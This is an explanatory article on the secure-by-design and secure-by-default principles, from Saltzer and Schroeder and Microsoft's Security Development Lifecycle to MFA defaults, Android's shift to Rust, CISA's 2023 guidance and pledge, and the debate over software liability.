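# Secure by Design and Secure by Default in Software and AI

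## What the two principles mean and where they come from

Secure by design and secure by default are two principles for protecting software, and the devices that run on it, against attack. Both put the work of security on the maker rather than the customer. A product is secure by design if its maker has built it from the start to provide reasonable protection against attackers getting in. It is secure by default if it protects users against common attacks as shipped, without setup or extra payment. These definitions roughly follow 2023 guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies, but Microsoft was using both names by 2004, and the ideas behind them date from the 1970s.

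A home wireless router shows how the two principles fit together. Suppose the maker writes careful code, encrypts the traffic and puts the settings page behind a password, but ships every unit with the password "admin". That password is a default, a setting that applies until somebody changes it, and many owners never will. Anyone who has read the manual and can reach the settings page can take over any router that still uses it, despite the encryption and careful code. Secure by default is part of secure by design because the maker chooses the default password, just as it chooses the encryption. Secure defaults aren't enough on their own, since a router with a unique password may still have a flaw that lets an attacker skip the password page.

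The attack surface of a product is every point where an attacker can try to get in, such as running services (programs that wait in the background for requests) and open network ports. In *Attack Surface*, a 2004 article for programmers, Michael Howard gave the most weight to the parts people can reach without logging in. Howard was a security manager at Microsoft and wrote much of the company's public guidance in those years.

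A vulnerability class is a family of flaws with the same root cause, which a design choice can remove together. In a buffer overrun, for example, a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory but accepts more data than fits, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker can craft the excess so that the computer runs it as instructions. A software maker can look for such flaws one at a time, or it can ban the functions that copy text without checking its length, as Microsoft did for new code, according to Howard's *How Do They Do It?* Even then, a programmer can get the length wrong. Howard (2003), *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, includes an email exchange in which a colleague tries to win an argument with a few lines of "perfectly secure" code, but miscalculates the buffer size. A programming language that automatically checks every length prevents nearly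 all of these flaws.

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, how, and what they could gain. The router's threat model would include a neighbor who wants free internet access and a criminal who wants to send the owner to a fake bank website.

### Fail-safe defaults

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information in computers. They started from the premise that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. In test after test, users had written programs that accessed information they weren't authorized to see. Saltzer and Schroeder intended the principles to make flaws rarer and less serious.

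Secure by default descends directly from "fail-safe defaults", one of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 design principles. Under this principle, a system refuses access unless somebody has explicitly granted it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to enter and people inside may use only in an emergency.

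The argument for denying access by default is that mistakes are safer and easier to notice. Suppose an administrator keeps a list of the people who may open a payroll file, and forgets a name. The employee left out can't work, complains, and is soon added. Now suppose the list contains the people who may not open the file, and the administrator forgets one of those. That employee can read everybody's salary and has no reason to report it. The error may remain for years, because normal use doesn't reveal it. Saltzer and Schroeder added that in a large system somebody will always fail to think about some of the files, and those files are safer if access is denied by default.

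Their list also contained "least privilege", the rule that every program and user should have only the powers the job requires. Both ideas reappeared almost unchanged in Microsoft's rules thirty years later.

### Microsoft's change of course in 2002

In the conference talk *The Security Development Lifecycle*, Lipner (2010) recalled that specialists in the 1980s treated security as a theoretical problem that would be solved forever once a system was proved secure. Customers did not want the results, and vendors canceled the projects. Epstein (2004), in *Review of the 20th Annual Computer Security Applications Conference*, mentions that Lipner himself had led the development of a high-security operating system at the computer maker DEC before his time at Microsoft.

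Personal computers and the internet changed the problem because strangers could now reach almost any machine. Microsoft at first repaired flaws as people reported them and assigned three program managers to review Windows. Its engineers believed they had done better with Windows XP, released in 2001. Then two worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine), Code Red and Nimda, appeared, along with a flaw in Universal Plug and Play, a Windows networking feature. Much of the trouble involved Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's web server (software that answers requests for web pages). CyBOK's *Secure Software Lifecycle* recounts that the advisory firm Gartner, which seldom warned clients against a specific product, told companies to stop using IIS. On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent all employees the memo known as the Trustworthy Computing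 directive.

Microsoft then held "security pushes", in which whole product teams stopped their ordinary work to take training, write threat models, review old code and change defaults. Some of the changes responded to a particular attack. For example, Nimda had spread by writing itself into shared folders on other computers. *Development Impacts of Security Changes in Windows Server 2003* (Howard, 2003) explains that Microsoft therefore changed the default for new shared folders from full control for everyone on the network to read-only access.

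The pushes crammed into a short period work that belonged throughout a product's development, and Microsoft went on to turn them into a permanent process. Lipner presented it at a conference in December 2004, and Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, published an updated account. They summed up its principles in the formula SD3+C, which has four parts:

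- Secure by design: the maker plans and writes the software so that it protects itself and the information it handles, and resists attack.
- Secure by default: the maker assumes that flaws remain, and sets the software up to limit the harm. It runs with the least privilege it needs, and features that few people need are off, or open only to a few users.
- Secure in deployment: the software comes with tools and guidance for using it safely, and updates are easy to install.
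- Communications: the maker prepares for the discovery of flaws and deals openly with customers, so that they can protect themselves.

Microsoft's formula lists secure by default alongside secure by design, whereas the definitions now in use make it part of secure by design. The reasoning for secure by default is the same in both. Howard wrote that secure by design means getting the code right from the outset, and that secure by default is "a recognition that you never will."

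Howard's rule of thumb was to ship a feature disabled, but easy to turn on, if fewer than 80 percent of customers use it. Microsoft kept the rule in its 2012 guidance to developers but acknowledged that the percentage is often hard to measure, because different kinds of customers use the same program differently. Some defaults are a compromise between on and off. Microsoft turned on the Windows XP firewall by default in 2004, which would have stopped home computers from sharing files and a printer. Howard reports that the engineers therefore left the necessary ports open, but only to machines on the same local network.

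### The Security Development Lifecycle

The permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), adds security work to each stage of an ordinary software project. Lipner and Howard describe six stages.

At the requirements stage, a central security team assigns the product team an adviser, known inside Microsoft as the "security buddy". The adviser and the product team write a plan with the product's security goals and the conditions it must meet before release. The product team writes most of the documents at the design stage. It identifies the components that everything else depends on, records the attack surface, and writes a threat model for each component, with a countermeasure for every serious threat. It may also add conditions for release, such as a period in which outsiders have reported no new flaws.

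The implementation stage produces the code and evidence that someone has tried to break it. Programmers follow rules that prevent known kinds of mistakes. Scanning tools check the code for suspicious patterns, "fuzzing" tools feed the program large amounts of malformed input to see if it fails, and trained colleagues read the parts most exposed to attack. At the verification stage, when the features are complete and outside users are testing the product, the team holds a security push that covers both the finished version and old code from earlier releases, which may have gone unexamined for years.

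Before release, the central security team carries out a Final Security Review of the product team's software and advises management on whether it is ready for customers. If the reviewers find a pattern of flaws, the product team is supposed to return to the stage that let them through as well as patch the flaws found. In the support stage, after release, Microsoft issues warnings and updates and investigates the cause of each reported flaw. It uses the findings to develop new training, tools and rules.

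Microsoft's security team considered threat modeling the most important part of its security process. It rated penetration testing, in which hired experts attack a nearly finished product, much lower as a way of finding flaws, because a test that finds many of them mainly shows that earlier work failed. Lipner and Howard acknowledge that this ranking is the team's opinion. Bug counts can't confirm or refute it, because the flaws a good threat model prevents are never counted. Microsoft nonetheless made the process compulsory for nearly all products that handled personal data, were supplied to organizations or connected to a network. Howard told eWeek that these were about 90 percent of the products the company shipped.

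### One flaw and the barriers in front of it

In March 2003, attackers were breaking into Windows 2000 web servers by exploiting a buffer overrun in ntdll.dll, a core Windows component (Microsoft, 2003, bulletin MS03-007). They reached it through WebDAV, an extension that lets authorized users edit a website's files remotely. The server editions of Windows 2000 installed and started the IIS web server by default, with WebDAV enabled, and IIS ran with the operating system's own privileges. Anyone who could open a web page on the machine could therefore take complete control of it with one malformed request.

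Microsoft tested Windows Server 2003, the next server version, and listed it as not affected, but gave no reason in the bulletin. The bulletin lists Windows XP as affected, even though XP did not install the web server by default. This suggests that the flaw was absent from Windows Server 2003, rather than present but unreachable.

If the flaw had been present, an attacker would still have found no web server to attack on a standard installation, because Microsoft no longer installed IIS by default. An administrator who added IIS got a version that could serve only static pages, and Microsoft's *IIS Installs in a Locked-Down Mode* lists WebDAV among the features that stayed off. Even with WebDAV turned on, size limits might have stopped the malformed request. For Windows 2000, the bulletin recommended a 16-kilobyte cap on the buffer that receives such requests. According to Symantec, the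 new web server came with a similar cap on each request header.

Had the overrun happened anyway, a check that the compiler builds into the program could have caught it. Later the same year, this check stopped the Blaster worm, which used a different flaw that Windows Server 2003 did contain. Microsoft's *Why Blaster did not infect Windows Server 2003* explains that the check detected the overrun and the system shut the process down, so the service crashed but the worm did not get in. An attacker who got past the check would still have landed in a process with few privileges. Howard wrote that the new web server ran its customers' code under a restricted account called Network Service, so a break-in no longer gave the attacker control of the whole machine.

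This sequence is a reconstruction based on how Microsoft shipped the product. No attacker is known to have followed it, and no attacker could have completed it if the component had no flaws.

Two other cases are better evidence for the effect of defaults alone, because the new product also contained the faulty code. Microsoft had delayed Windows Server 2003 for a complete security review of its code, but by July 2003 it still needed its first patch, for a buffer overrun in the part of Windows that converts web pages. Bekker (2003) reported in *Windows Server 2003 Gets First Patch* that older versions of Windows were in serious danger, while the locked-down browser settings in Windows Server 2003 blocked automatic attacks. In early 2004 Microsoft repaired a flaw in PCT, an encryption protocol that hardly anyone still used. Windows 2000 web servers that offered encrypted connections had PCT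 switched on and needed the repair urgently. Howard noted that Windows Server 2003 contained the same defect but had PCT off by default.

### What the counts show

Howard also tried to quantify exposure. His group listed 17 kinds of entry point that attackers had used against Windows, weighted each from 0.1 to 1.0 by how dangerous it was, and added up the weights for a standard installation. Windows 2000 scored 348.9 and Windows Server 2003 scored 173.9, or 188.8 with the web server added. Howard cautioned that the score measures how much there is to attack, not how good the code is, and that a maker could lower it artificially by routing several functions through a single entry point. The score also depends on weights that Microsoft's own staff chose.

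To find out whether customers were any safer, Lipner and Howard counted security bulletins, the notices Microsoft publishes when it fixes a flaw. They made three comparisons, and the later software did better in each:

| Product | What they compared | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Windows server | Windows 2000 against Windows Server 2003, critical and important bulletins only | The year after each release |
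| SQL Server 2000 (database) | Before and after Service Pack 3 | 24 months each |
| Exchange 2000 Server (email) | Before and after Service Pack 3 | 18 months each |

The redesigned web server, IIS 6, needed one bulletin in its first two years. Howard later put the overall reduction in security defects at 50 to 60 percent, without showing the data.

These results are encouraging but weak evidence, and Lipner and Howard called it "premature" to make conclusive claims. They had no comparable product that Microsoft developed in the old way over the same years to serve as a control. Two of the three comparisons follow a single product as it ages, and the count might have fallen anyway once people had found the easy flaws. The database and email teams had held only a security push before their service packs, so their figures provide little evidence about the full lifecycle.

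Microsoft counted its own bulletins and decided what went into each. One bulletin can cover several flaws, as the one that fixed PCT did. The company had no formal severity scale when Windows 2000 came out, so its staff rated those older bulletins afterwards.

The number of bulletins also depends on how many people were looking for flaws, since a bulletin usually appears because somebody found one. Howard had observed that attackers prefer popular targets, so a new server system with few users may attract less attention in its first year. That would lower its count and make it look more secure. But more people were hunting for flaws in Microsoft products in 2003 than in 2000, which would raise the count. The totals don't show which effect was larger.

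The totals also don't distinguish the effects of better code from those of safer default settings. The only bulletin against IIS 6 concerned WebDAV, and it counts in full toward the product's total even though a server with its original settings was never exposed.

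## Why the starting settings matter and what safe ones cost

Default settings matter mainly because most people never change them. Many owners don't know that a setting exists, and those who find it may not understand how it affects the attack surface. Others have more urgent work to do. In *Introducing security defaults*, Weinert (2020), who directed identity security at Microsoft, described typical customers of the company's cloud services as people who want the shortest path to working email and document sharing. Weinert wrote that they "won't configure security settings until they've been hacked".

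The maker is also better placed than its customers to choose the starting settings. It knows the product, can hire people who understand attacks, and has to choose only once. If it leaves the choice to customers, each of them has to discover the danger, work out the remedy and apply it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program with a safeguard has a million installations, and that only 5 percent of owners ever change any setting. If the safeguard ships off, it protects at most the 50,000 installations whose owners change settings. If it ships on, it protects at least the other 950,000, so the maker's decision affects at least 900,000 installations. If each customer needed ten minutes to find and understand the setting, turning it on for those 900,000 would take 150,000 hours.

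The example assumes that the safeguard itself doesn't drive people to change their settings, but a strict one might. If a share q of users find it annoying enough to switch off, and each user who keeps it gains a benefit b, the average benefit across all users is b(1 − q). Suppose a strict default is worth 10 to each user who keeps it, but 60 percent switch it off. The average benefit is 10 × 0.4 = 4. A milder default worth only 6, which 10 percent switch off, averages 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. Among a million users, the milder default protects 900,000 instead of 400,000, and it does more good in total even though each of them is less well protected. The strict default would do more good only if fewer than 46 percent of users switched it off.

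This calculation assumes that people who reject the strict default have no protection. If the product offered them the milder safeguard instead, and all 60 percent accepted it, the average would rise to 4 + 6 × 0.6 = 7.6. The formula also gives all users equal weight, although an administrator who turns off a safeguard may expose hundreds of colleagues. It also leaves out the time and irritation of the people who keep the safeguard on.

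### Sign-in protection at Microsoft and Google

Multifactor authentication (MFA) asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a tap on the owner's phone. A thief who has only the password can't get in. Microsoft spent years trying to persuade organizations to use it, and in November 2023 Microsoft published the results of each attempt:

| When | What Microsoft did | Users with MFA |
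|---|---|---|
| By 2017 | Promoted it to organizations | 0.7% |
| From 2018 | Made it free for every customer | 1.8% a year later |
| From 2019 | Turned it on by default for new customers | More than 25% |
| From 2022 | Began turning it on for existing customers who had never touched their security settings | Just over 37% by November 2023 |

Making MFA free raised its use by only about one percentage point in a year, so price was not the main obstacle. The default raised use much more, though Microsoft attributes part of the 25 percent to changes in work during the pandemic. The starting point is also uncertain, because Weinert's figure of about 9 percent of organizations' users in early 2020 was the "most optimistic measurement". Even so, by late 2023 the defaults accounted for more than half of all MFA use in the service.

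More than 80 percent of new customers and more than 94 percent of existing ones kept the defaults. In the formula, q was therefore below 20 percent for the new customers and below 6 percent for the existing ones. The existing customers were more likely to keep the defaults because Microsoft had picked organizations that had never changed a security setting, and had started with those that weren't using old programs the change would break. Some of the organizations that opted out lost nothing, though. According to Weinert, most of the early ones to opt out moved to Conditional Access, a Microsoft service for writing more detailed sign-in rules.

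Weinert (2022) reported in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* that organizations with the defaults suffered 80 percent less compromise than Microsoft's customers overall. Because this compares different organizations rather than the same ones before and after, the groups could differ in risk for reasons unrelated to the defaults. Organizations without the defaults included small firms with outdated software and large ones that attackers may prefer. The defaults also block old sign-in methods that can't handle MFA, which probably accounts for some of the benefit.

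Weinert also wrote that more than 99.9 percent of hacked accounts had no MFA. That figure means little without knowing what share of all accounts had no MFA. When only 1.8 percent of users had MFA, about 98 percent of hacked accounts would have lacked it even if MFA gave no protection. By 2022, when roughly a quarter of users had it, the figure was much stronger evidence that MFA works, though organizations with MFA may have been more careful in other ways.

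Google compared the same users before and after enrolling them in two-step verification, its name for a second proof at sign-in. In 2021, Google's *Making sign-in safer and more convenient* announced that the company would enroll another 150 million users by the end of the year. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reported that Google had done so and that the number of compromised accounts among those users had fallen by 50 percent. Kim, who directed account security at Google, told Dark Reading, in *Google Cuts User Account Compromises in Half With Simple Change*, that the first users might have been more security-conscious than average and that later groups might benefit more. The 50 percent figure could also overstate the effect of two-step verification. Google gave no figures for similar users who weren't enrolled over the same months, so some of the drop may have come from its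 other defenses or from a lull in attacks.

### Android's change of programming language

A design change can protect people without any setting. Buffer overruns are a type of memory-safety flaw, a vulnerability in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. C and C++ leave most of the checking to the programmer, while languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin do most of it automatically. Around 2019 the team behind Android, Google's phone operating system, began shifting new code to the safer languages and left most of the old code in place.

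Memory-safety flaws made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 percent in 2024, according to Google (2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share had dropped below 20 percent for the first time. The number of these flaws also fell, so the share did not shrink only because other flaws became more common. The Hacker News (2025) gives 223 memory-safety flaws for 2019, and Google projected 36 for 2024 from the 27 it had recorded by September. These figures imply that other kinds of flaw rose from roughly 70 to roughly 115 a year. A safer language does little to prevent some of these, such as missing permission checks.

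The count could fall so far while most of the code was still in unsafe languages because flaws become rarer as people find and fix them. If flaws survive for λ years on average, the number per line after t years is proportional to e^(−t/λ). Google found an average lifetime of about 2.5 years in its own projects, so new code has e², or about 7.4, times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. With the longer lifetimes typical of open-source software, the factor is 3.4. Most flaws are therefore in recent code, so a maker can prevent most of them by writing only its new code in a safer language.

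This is again a company's own before-and-after comparison, with no version of Android that stayed with C++ as a control. Google was also improving its old code over the same years and acknowledges that this may have helped. Comparing the languages within Android also suggests that Rust reduces memory-safety flaws. Vander Stoep counted one potential flaw of this kind in about 5 million lines of Rust, against a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. People have had much longer to search the older code, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

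The one flaw was a buffer overrun in a section of Rust code where programmers can bypass some of the language's checks. Google caught it before release. Android's memory allocator, which puts off-limits zones around some blocks of memory, would have made it impossible to exploit anyway. Howard's advice to assume that some flaws remain still applies to code written in a safer language.

Makers often object that secure design costs too much, and CISA and its partner agencies concede that it may raise development costs. However, Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers at Google and found that those in Rust, a memory-safe language, spent about 25 percent less time in review than those in C++. Programmers also had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. The teams chose what to write in Rust, so the language may not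 explain all of the difference, and these measures leave out the cost of training people and making Rust and C++ work together.

### Prompts that people stop reading

Microsoft's sign-in defaults require a second proof of identity from most users mainly when they sign in on a new device or app. An earlier Microsoft default, User Account Control (UAC) in Windows Vista, interrupted people far more often. It asked for permission before a program made changes to the system. This addressed a real weakness. Fathi explained in *User Account Control* that outside companies, about 75 percent of machines had a single account with full administrator powers, which every program the owner ran could use. Vista withheld those powers from a program until the owner clicked to approve, and it showed the prompt in a protected screen mode where malicious software couldn't fake it.

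In Vista's first months, User Account Control (UAC) prompts appeared in half of all sessions. Fathi, who led development of the Windows core, reported that home administrators approved 89 percent of them, and 91 percent after the first major update. In a laboratory study, only 13 percent of participants could explain specifically why a prompt had appeared. Some expert users turned UAC off.

The approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because most prompts followed something the user had just asked for, and an attentive person would have approved nearly all of them too. If one prompt in a thousand came from malicious software (an invented figure), someone who always clicked "continue" would be right 999 times and might never learn about the exception, so clicking could easily become a habit. The 13 percent figure is more worrying, because people who don't know why a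 prompt has appeared can't recognize the one they should refuse.

Microsoft set out to make the prompts clearer and to reduce the number that came from Windows components, which produced about 40 percent of them. In tests of new designs for Windows 7, the next version, 83 percent of participants could explain the prompt. That is a large improvement in understanding, but it doesn't show how many would have refused a malicious program. Microsoft also planned to let administrators choose which notifications they received, so that annoyed users could reduce the prompts instead of turning them off.

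UAC's clearest success was getting other software makers to change their programs. Many programs had required administrator rights unnecessarily, and their users now saw a prompt every time. By August 2008, the number of programs and tasks that triggered prompts had fallen from 775,312 to 168,149. Even people who never read the prompts benefited, because less of their software could damage the whole system. Prompts are becoming more common again, both in AI agents and in Windows. Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026) describes new prompts for programs that try to use files, the camera or the microphone.

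### Old software and support costs

The fall in UAC prompts is also a partial answer to the complaint that safe defaults break older software. Once a default is widespread, other software makers have a reason to adapt, but until they do, some people will have programs that don't work.

Microsoft has had the same problem with UAC's planned successor. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* describes a feature that grants full powers for a single task, through a separate hidden account, and then withdraws them. Programs that run under the hidden account lose access to the user's network drives and saved settings. Microsoft advises against using the feature on machines that need Hyper-V or the Windows Subsystem for Linux, two tools for running other operating systems inside Windows. The company included the feature in an October 2025 update and then pulled it. According to release notes quoted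 in *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*, Microsoft later began releasing it again, turned off by default. Judging by the MFA figures, few users are likely to turn it on.

The October 2023 edition of *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, guidance from CISA and its partner agencies, advises software makers to put security ahead of compatibility, even when removing an unsafe feature breaks something. A gradual change is often more practical. When Microsoft introduced a set of ready-made sign-in rules in 2023, the rules only recorded what they would have done for the first 90 days, so administrators could find the programs that would fail and make exceptions. Microsoft is taking a similar approach to a coming default under which Windows will run only properly signed software. Windows will first show people how their programs behave, and it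 will allow exceptions for particular programs. However, a gradual change leaves customers exposed for longer.

Support costs are harder to judge. Requiring a second proof of identity can lock people out of their accounts, for example when they lose a phone, and Dark Reading predicted that account recovery would be the next problem. In 2013 Microsoft began to require a second way of reaching the owner of every consumer account, such as a phone number, and the results were better than its staff had feared. Microsoft reports that the share of people who recovered a forgotten password without help rose from 16 percent to more than 90 percent, and that it kept more of its customers. These figures are Microsoft's own and concern a requirement rather than a default, but they suggest that a safeguard can sometimes reduce support work.

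### Choice, and the guides that explain it

No single default suits every customer. A large organization may need an emergency account that still works when the MFA system fails, or may run automated tasks that can't complete an MFA prompt. Weinert told such customers that the sign-in defaults weren't for them and directed them to Conditional Access. CISA gives two pieces of advice that a maker can't follow for the same feature. It suggests ready-made templates for customers who accept different amounts of risk, but it also warns that every additional setting burdens the user and that the safe choice should ideally be built in, with no setting at all.

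Experts have a related complaint, more about authority than convenience. Coding Horror's *Windows Vista*, a post on a programming blog, called it "awfully paternalistic" to let people log in as administrators and then treat them as ordinary users. The usual reply is that experts can change a default. That was true of UAC, although Fathi admitted that the switch was hard to find. It is no longer true of sign-in to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, where Microsoft has made MFA mandatory for all users. A requirement needs a different defense, such as that an administrator who accepts a risk usually accepts it for other people too.

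CISA proposes handling exceptions by replacing hardening guides with loosening guides. A hardening guide is a set of instructions for making a product safer than it was when shipped. Many customers never find it. Others lack the expertise to follow it, or follow it correctly and gain little because its writer didn't understand attackers. Attackers can also use it to learn which weak settings to look for. A loosening guide starts from a safe product and explains how to relax each protection, what that allows and what it risks.

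For the home router described earlier, a hardening guide might tell the owner to turn off remote access to the settings page. A loosening guide would explain how to turn it on and warn that anyone on the internet could then try to log in. An owner who doesn't read the guide has an exposed router in the first case and a safe one in the second. If the safe router lacks something the owner needs, the owner will notice and look for the instructions. Saltzer and Schroeder used the same reasoning to argue for denying access by default.

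For organizations with technical staff, loosening guides largely answer both complaints. Customers with unusual needs can deliberately depart from the default, so it no longer has to suit everybody. Experts keep control and learn the security risks of each change. CISA wants a customer's senior executives to make these decisions, weighing security against other business needs.

A family or a two-person business has no such executives, and someone annoyed by a safeguard may copy the first instructions they find in a web search, without being told of the risk. Makers can reduce that danger by putting the warning next to the switch and repeating it while the product is in an unsafe state, as CISA also recommends, but too many warnings would bring back the problem of UAC. A loosening guide also can't help an expert if the maker has removed the setting.

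## What governments have asked of software and AI makers since 2023

A maker can often protect its customers more cheaply than they can protect themselves, yet many products still ship with weak settings and familiar flaws. The usual explanation is that shipping early brings a maker customers and revenue, while the customers bear most of the losses when somebody breaks in. Buyers can't easily correct this, because they can compare prices and features but rarely know how secure a product is before they buy it.

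A maker profits from preventing a class of vulnerabilities only if prevention costs less than the maker's own share of the expected losses, which it bears mainly through lost business. Prevention is worth the money to the maker and its customers together whenever it costs less than the total expected losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that prevention would cost $2 million, including sales lost through delay, and that the flaws would cause expected losses of $10 million, of which the maker would bear 10 percent. The maker would have to spend $2 million to save itself $1 million, so it ships the flaws, and its customers lose $9 million. A government can try to lower the cost of prevention, for example by sharing tools and methods, or to raise the maker's share of the losses through publicity, purchasing or law.

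Microsoft's reforms of 2002 fit this account, because Gartner's advice to abandon the company's web server had made insecurity expensive for Microsoft. There is also some evidence that makers leave preventable flaws in place. In 2007 MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, named 13 "unforgivable" kinds of software defect. CISA points out that 10 of them were still on MITRE's 2024 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. But the list always has 25 entries, so these defects could remain on it even if every kind of flaw had become rarer.

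### The guidance of 2023

In guidance published on April 13, 2023, CISA and nine other agencies, from seven countries in all, asked software makers to take over much of the work of security. Hundreds of companies, trade associations and individuals commented, most often asking for more detail. In the October revision, 18 organizations stated that the guidance's three principles also apply to makers of AI systems and models.

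The first principle is to take ownership of customers' security. A maker should judge itself by what happens to its customers rather than by how much it spends. It should remove default passwords, study how customers set up the product, and supply activity logs at no extra charge, since many customers learn the value of logs only after a break-in. If a break-in succeeds because a safeguard was off, the maker should consider turning it on for everyone instead of blaming the customer.

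The agencies also object to extra charges for single sign-on, which lets staff reach many programs through one well-protected account. Some makers reply that few customers ask for it and that it costs more to maintain. CISA answers that few customers will complain or bargain, and that some don't understand the benefit. It adds that makers already include the cost of other essentials, such as keeping data intact, in the price everybody pays. This argument is persuasive for protections that nearly everyone needs, but if makers do the same with a feature that only some customers use, the rest help pay for it.

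The second principle is "radical transparency and accountability". It asks makers to publish figures such as the share of customers using MFA or the latest version, along with outline threat models and complete records of flaws and their root causes. Buyers could then compare products on security. The agencies answer the objection that this helps attackers by saying that attackers already manage without it. They also warn against treating a high number of published flaws as a bad sign, because the number depends on how hard people search, as with Microsoft's bulletin counts.

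The third principle is that top managers must lead. A maker should name a senior executive responsible for secure design, report to its board on customers' security, and consider that security when deciding promotions and bonuses. Some readers had asked whether this was necessary for a company that already followed the other two principles. The October edition quotes the quality expert J. M. Juran, who knew of no company that had become a leader in quality without the personal involvement of its upper managers. This suggests that their involvement is necessary but doesn't show that it is enough, because Juran was describing only companies that had succeeded.

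In the October revision, the agencies took a firmer position on price. They called security a right, whereas in April they had called it "closer to the standard every customer should expect". They were less strict about technique. In April they had written that measures that make memory flaws harder to exploit were useful for old code but didn't count as secure by design. They dropped that judgment in October, though they still preferred safer programming languages.

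The agencies concede that development costs may rise, that small makers may struggle with many of the suggestions, that few makers of any size could adopt them all at once, and that products built this way will still have flaws. They expect makers to save on maintenance and patching in the long term, but give no figures. Makers would need little urging if the savings were large and quick. The guidance has no legal force and contains few pass-or-fail tests. One such test is that a maker can't count as delivering secure by design products if it fails basic practices, such as requiring its own employees to use MFA that resists fake sign-in pages.

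### The Secure by Design Pledge

In May 2024 CISA turned part of the guidance into a public promise for makers of business software. Companies that sign CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* undertake to make a good-faith effort toward seven goals within a year:

- Increase customers' use of MFA.
- Reduce default passwords that every copy of a product shares.
- Significantly reduce one or more vulnerability classes.
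- Get more customers to install security patches.
- Publish a policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws without fear of legal action.
- Publish accurate records of flaws, including root causes, and do so promptly for serious ones.
- Give customers better evidence of break-ins, such as activity logs.

The pledge doesn't cover consumer products or physical devices, such as home routers, though makers may report progress on them if they wish.

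CISA's secure-by-design pledge began with 68 signers. The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* reported 248 signers after six months, and Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* counted 367 on CISA's list in July 2026. These numbers don't measure what the companies have delivered, and CISA neither enforces the pledge nor verifies that signers keep it.

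Jack Cable, a senior adviser who helped lead the work at CISA, told The Record in late 2024 that the agency wanted a civil-society organization to review progress, so that CISA wouldn't be both organizer and judge. Companies that failed to report would stay on the list, where others could see that they hadn't reported. Cable knew of about 15 concrete reports at that point, but no signer had yet reached its deadline. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* later linked to accounts from only ten companies, even after Microsoft had published its one-year report. Other signers may have reported elsewhere, but there appears to have been no independent review of all the signers.

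The analyst firm theCUBE Research observed that there is no real mechanism for telling which signers keep their promises, and this is true of most of the goals. Anyone can check whether a maker has a policy for reporting flaws or whether its flaw records include root causes, but outsiders can't easily count the default passwords across a company's products or tell whether a vulnerability class is shrinking. Cable acknowledged that there is no single source of data for either.

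The pledge's goals are also vague. CISA asks signers for "measurable progress" but sets no minimum, so a maker that raised MFA use from 10 to 11 percent could report success. A signer may start with a few products and a single vulnerability class. CISA allowed this flexibility because it wanted goals that companies "felt comfortable committing to", as Cable put it. An industry coalition was pleased that CISA had taken its feedback, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

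It is hard to tell how much the pledge changed. The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* reports that Fortinet had eliminated default passwords and Sophos had made MFA compulsory before they signed. Amazon's cloud division said that nearly 700,000 customers had adopted MFA for the first time, but its count began in April 2024, before the pledge existed. Okta, which sells sign-in services, offers better evidence that the pledge had an effect. It said that making the commitment had exposed exceptions to its safe defaults, and it set out to raise MFA use among its customers' administrators from 91 to 100 percent. Fortinet turned on automatic updates for its entry-level devices after signing. The companies reported all of this themselves, and they might have made the same changes anyway.

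Outsiders can score voluntary promises if enough information is public. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) rated companies on eight AI commitments that the White House obtained in 2023. Overall scores ranged from 13.3 to 83.3 percent. The average was only 23 percent for protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy. The researchers recommended clearer commitments and public verification, and the Secure by Design Pledge would also benefit from more of both.

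### The dispute over liability

Letting customers recover their losses in court would raise s more directly. Software makers commonly disclaim responsibility for these losses in their licenses. In March 2023, the White House's National Cybersecurity Strategy called for a law that would hold software makers liable if they fail to take reasonable precautions, with a "safe harbor" to protect those that follow recognized secure development practices. Congress has not passed such a law.

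Supporters of liability often compare software with cars. CISA makes the same comparison in an argument that doesn't depend on liability. It says people once blamed drivers for deaths that safer design could have prevented, and now blame users for failing to install updates. Opponents reply that a criminal causes the harm, sometimes after the customer has ignored a patch. They add that all software has flaws, so courts would struggle to decide which ones a careful maker would have avoided. Legal costs would be hardest on small makers, and perhaps on volunteers who write open-source software (code that anyone may use and change). Makers that feared lawsuits might also publish less about flaws in their products, contrary to the second principle of the 2023 guidance.

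Much depends on whether a law could clearly define reasonable care. A shared default password clearly falls short, because makers have long known the danger and can avoid it cheaply, but a subtle mistake that survived competent review is harder to judge. A safe harbor avoids some hard cases because it depends on how the maker worked rather than on the flaw, but it could reward good paperwork more than good products.

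Voluntary guidance may also gain legal weight. *The US Government is Working Globally to Shift Cyber Duties*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley, described the April 2023 guidance as setting new expectations for private companies. A customer suing a maker could cite those expectations as evidence of what a careful company does.

Some of the guidance's supporters have put more emphasis on the market. Beard (2025) reported in *Former CISA officials call for market incentives as next step* that Cable, who by then headed a software security company, wanted customers to press suppliers for safer products. A bank or a government department can do that by refusing to buy, but a family has much less bargaining power.

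The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. People can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost personal data without proving that the maker was negligent, and courts can consider poor cybersecurity when deciding whether a product was defective. Businesses can't use the directive to claim their own losses, so it leaves out much of the cost of cyberattacks on companies.

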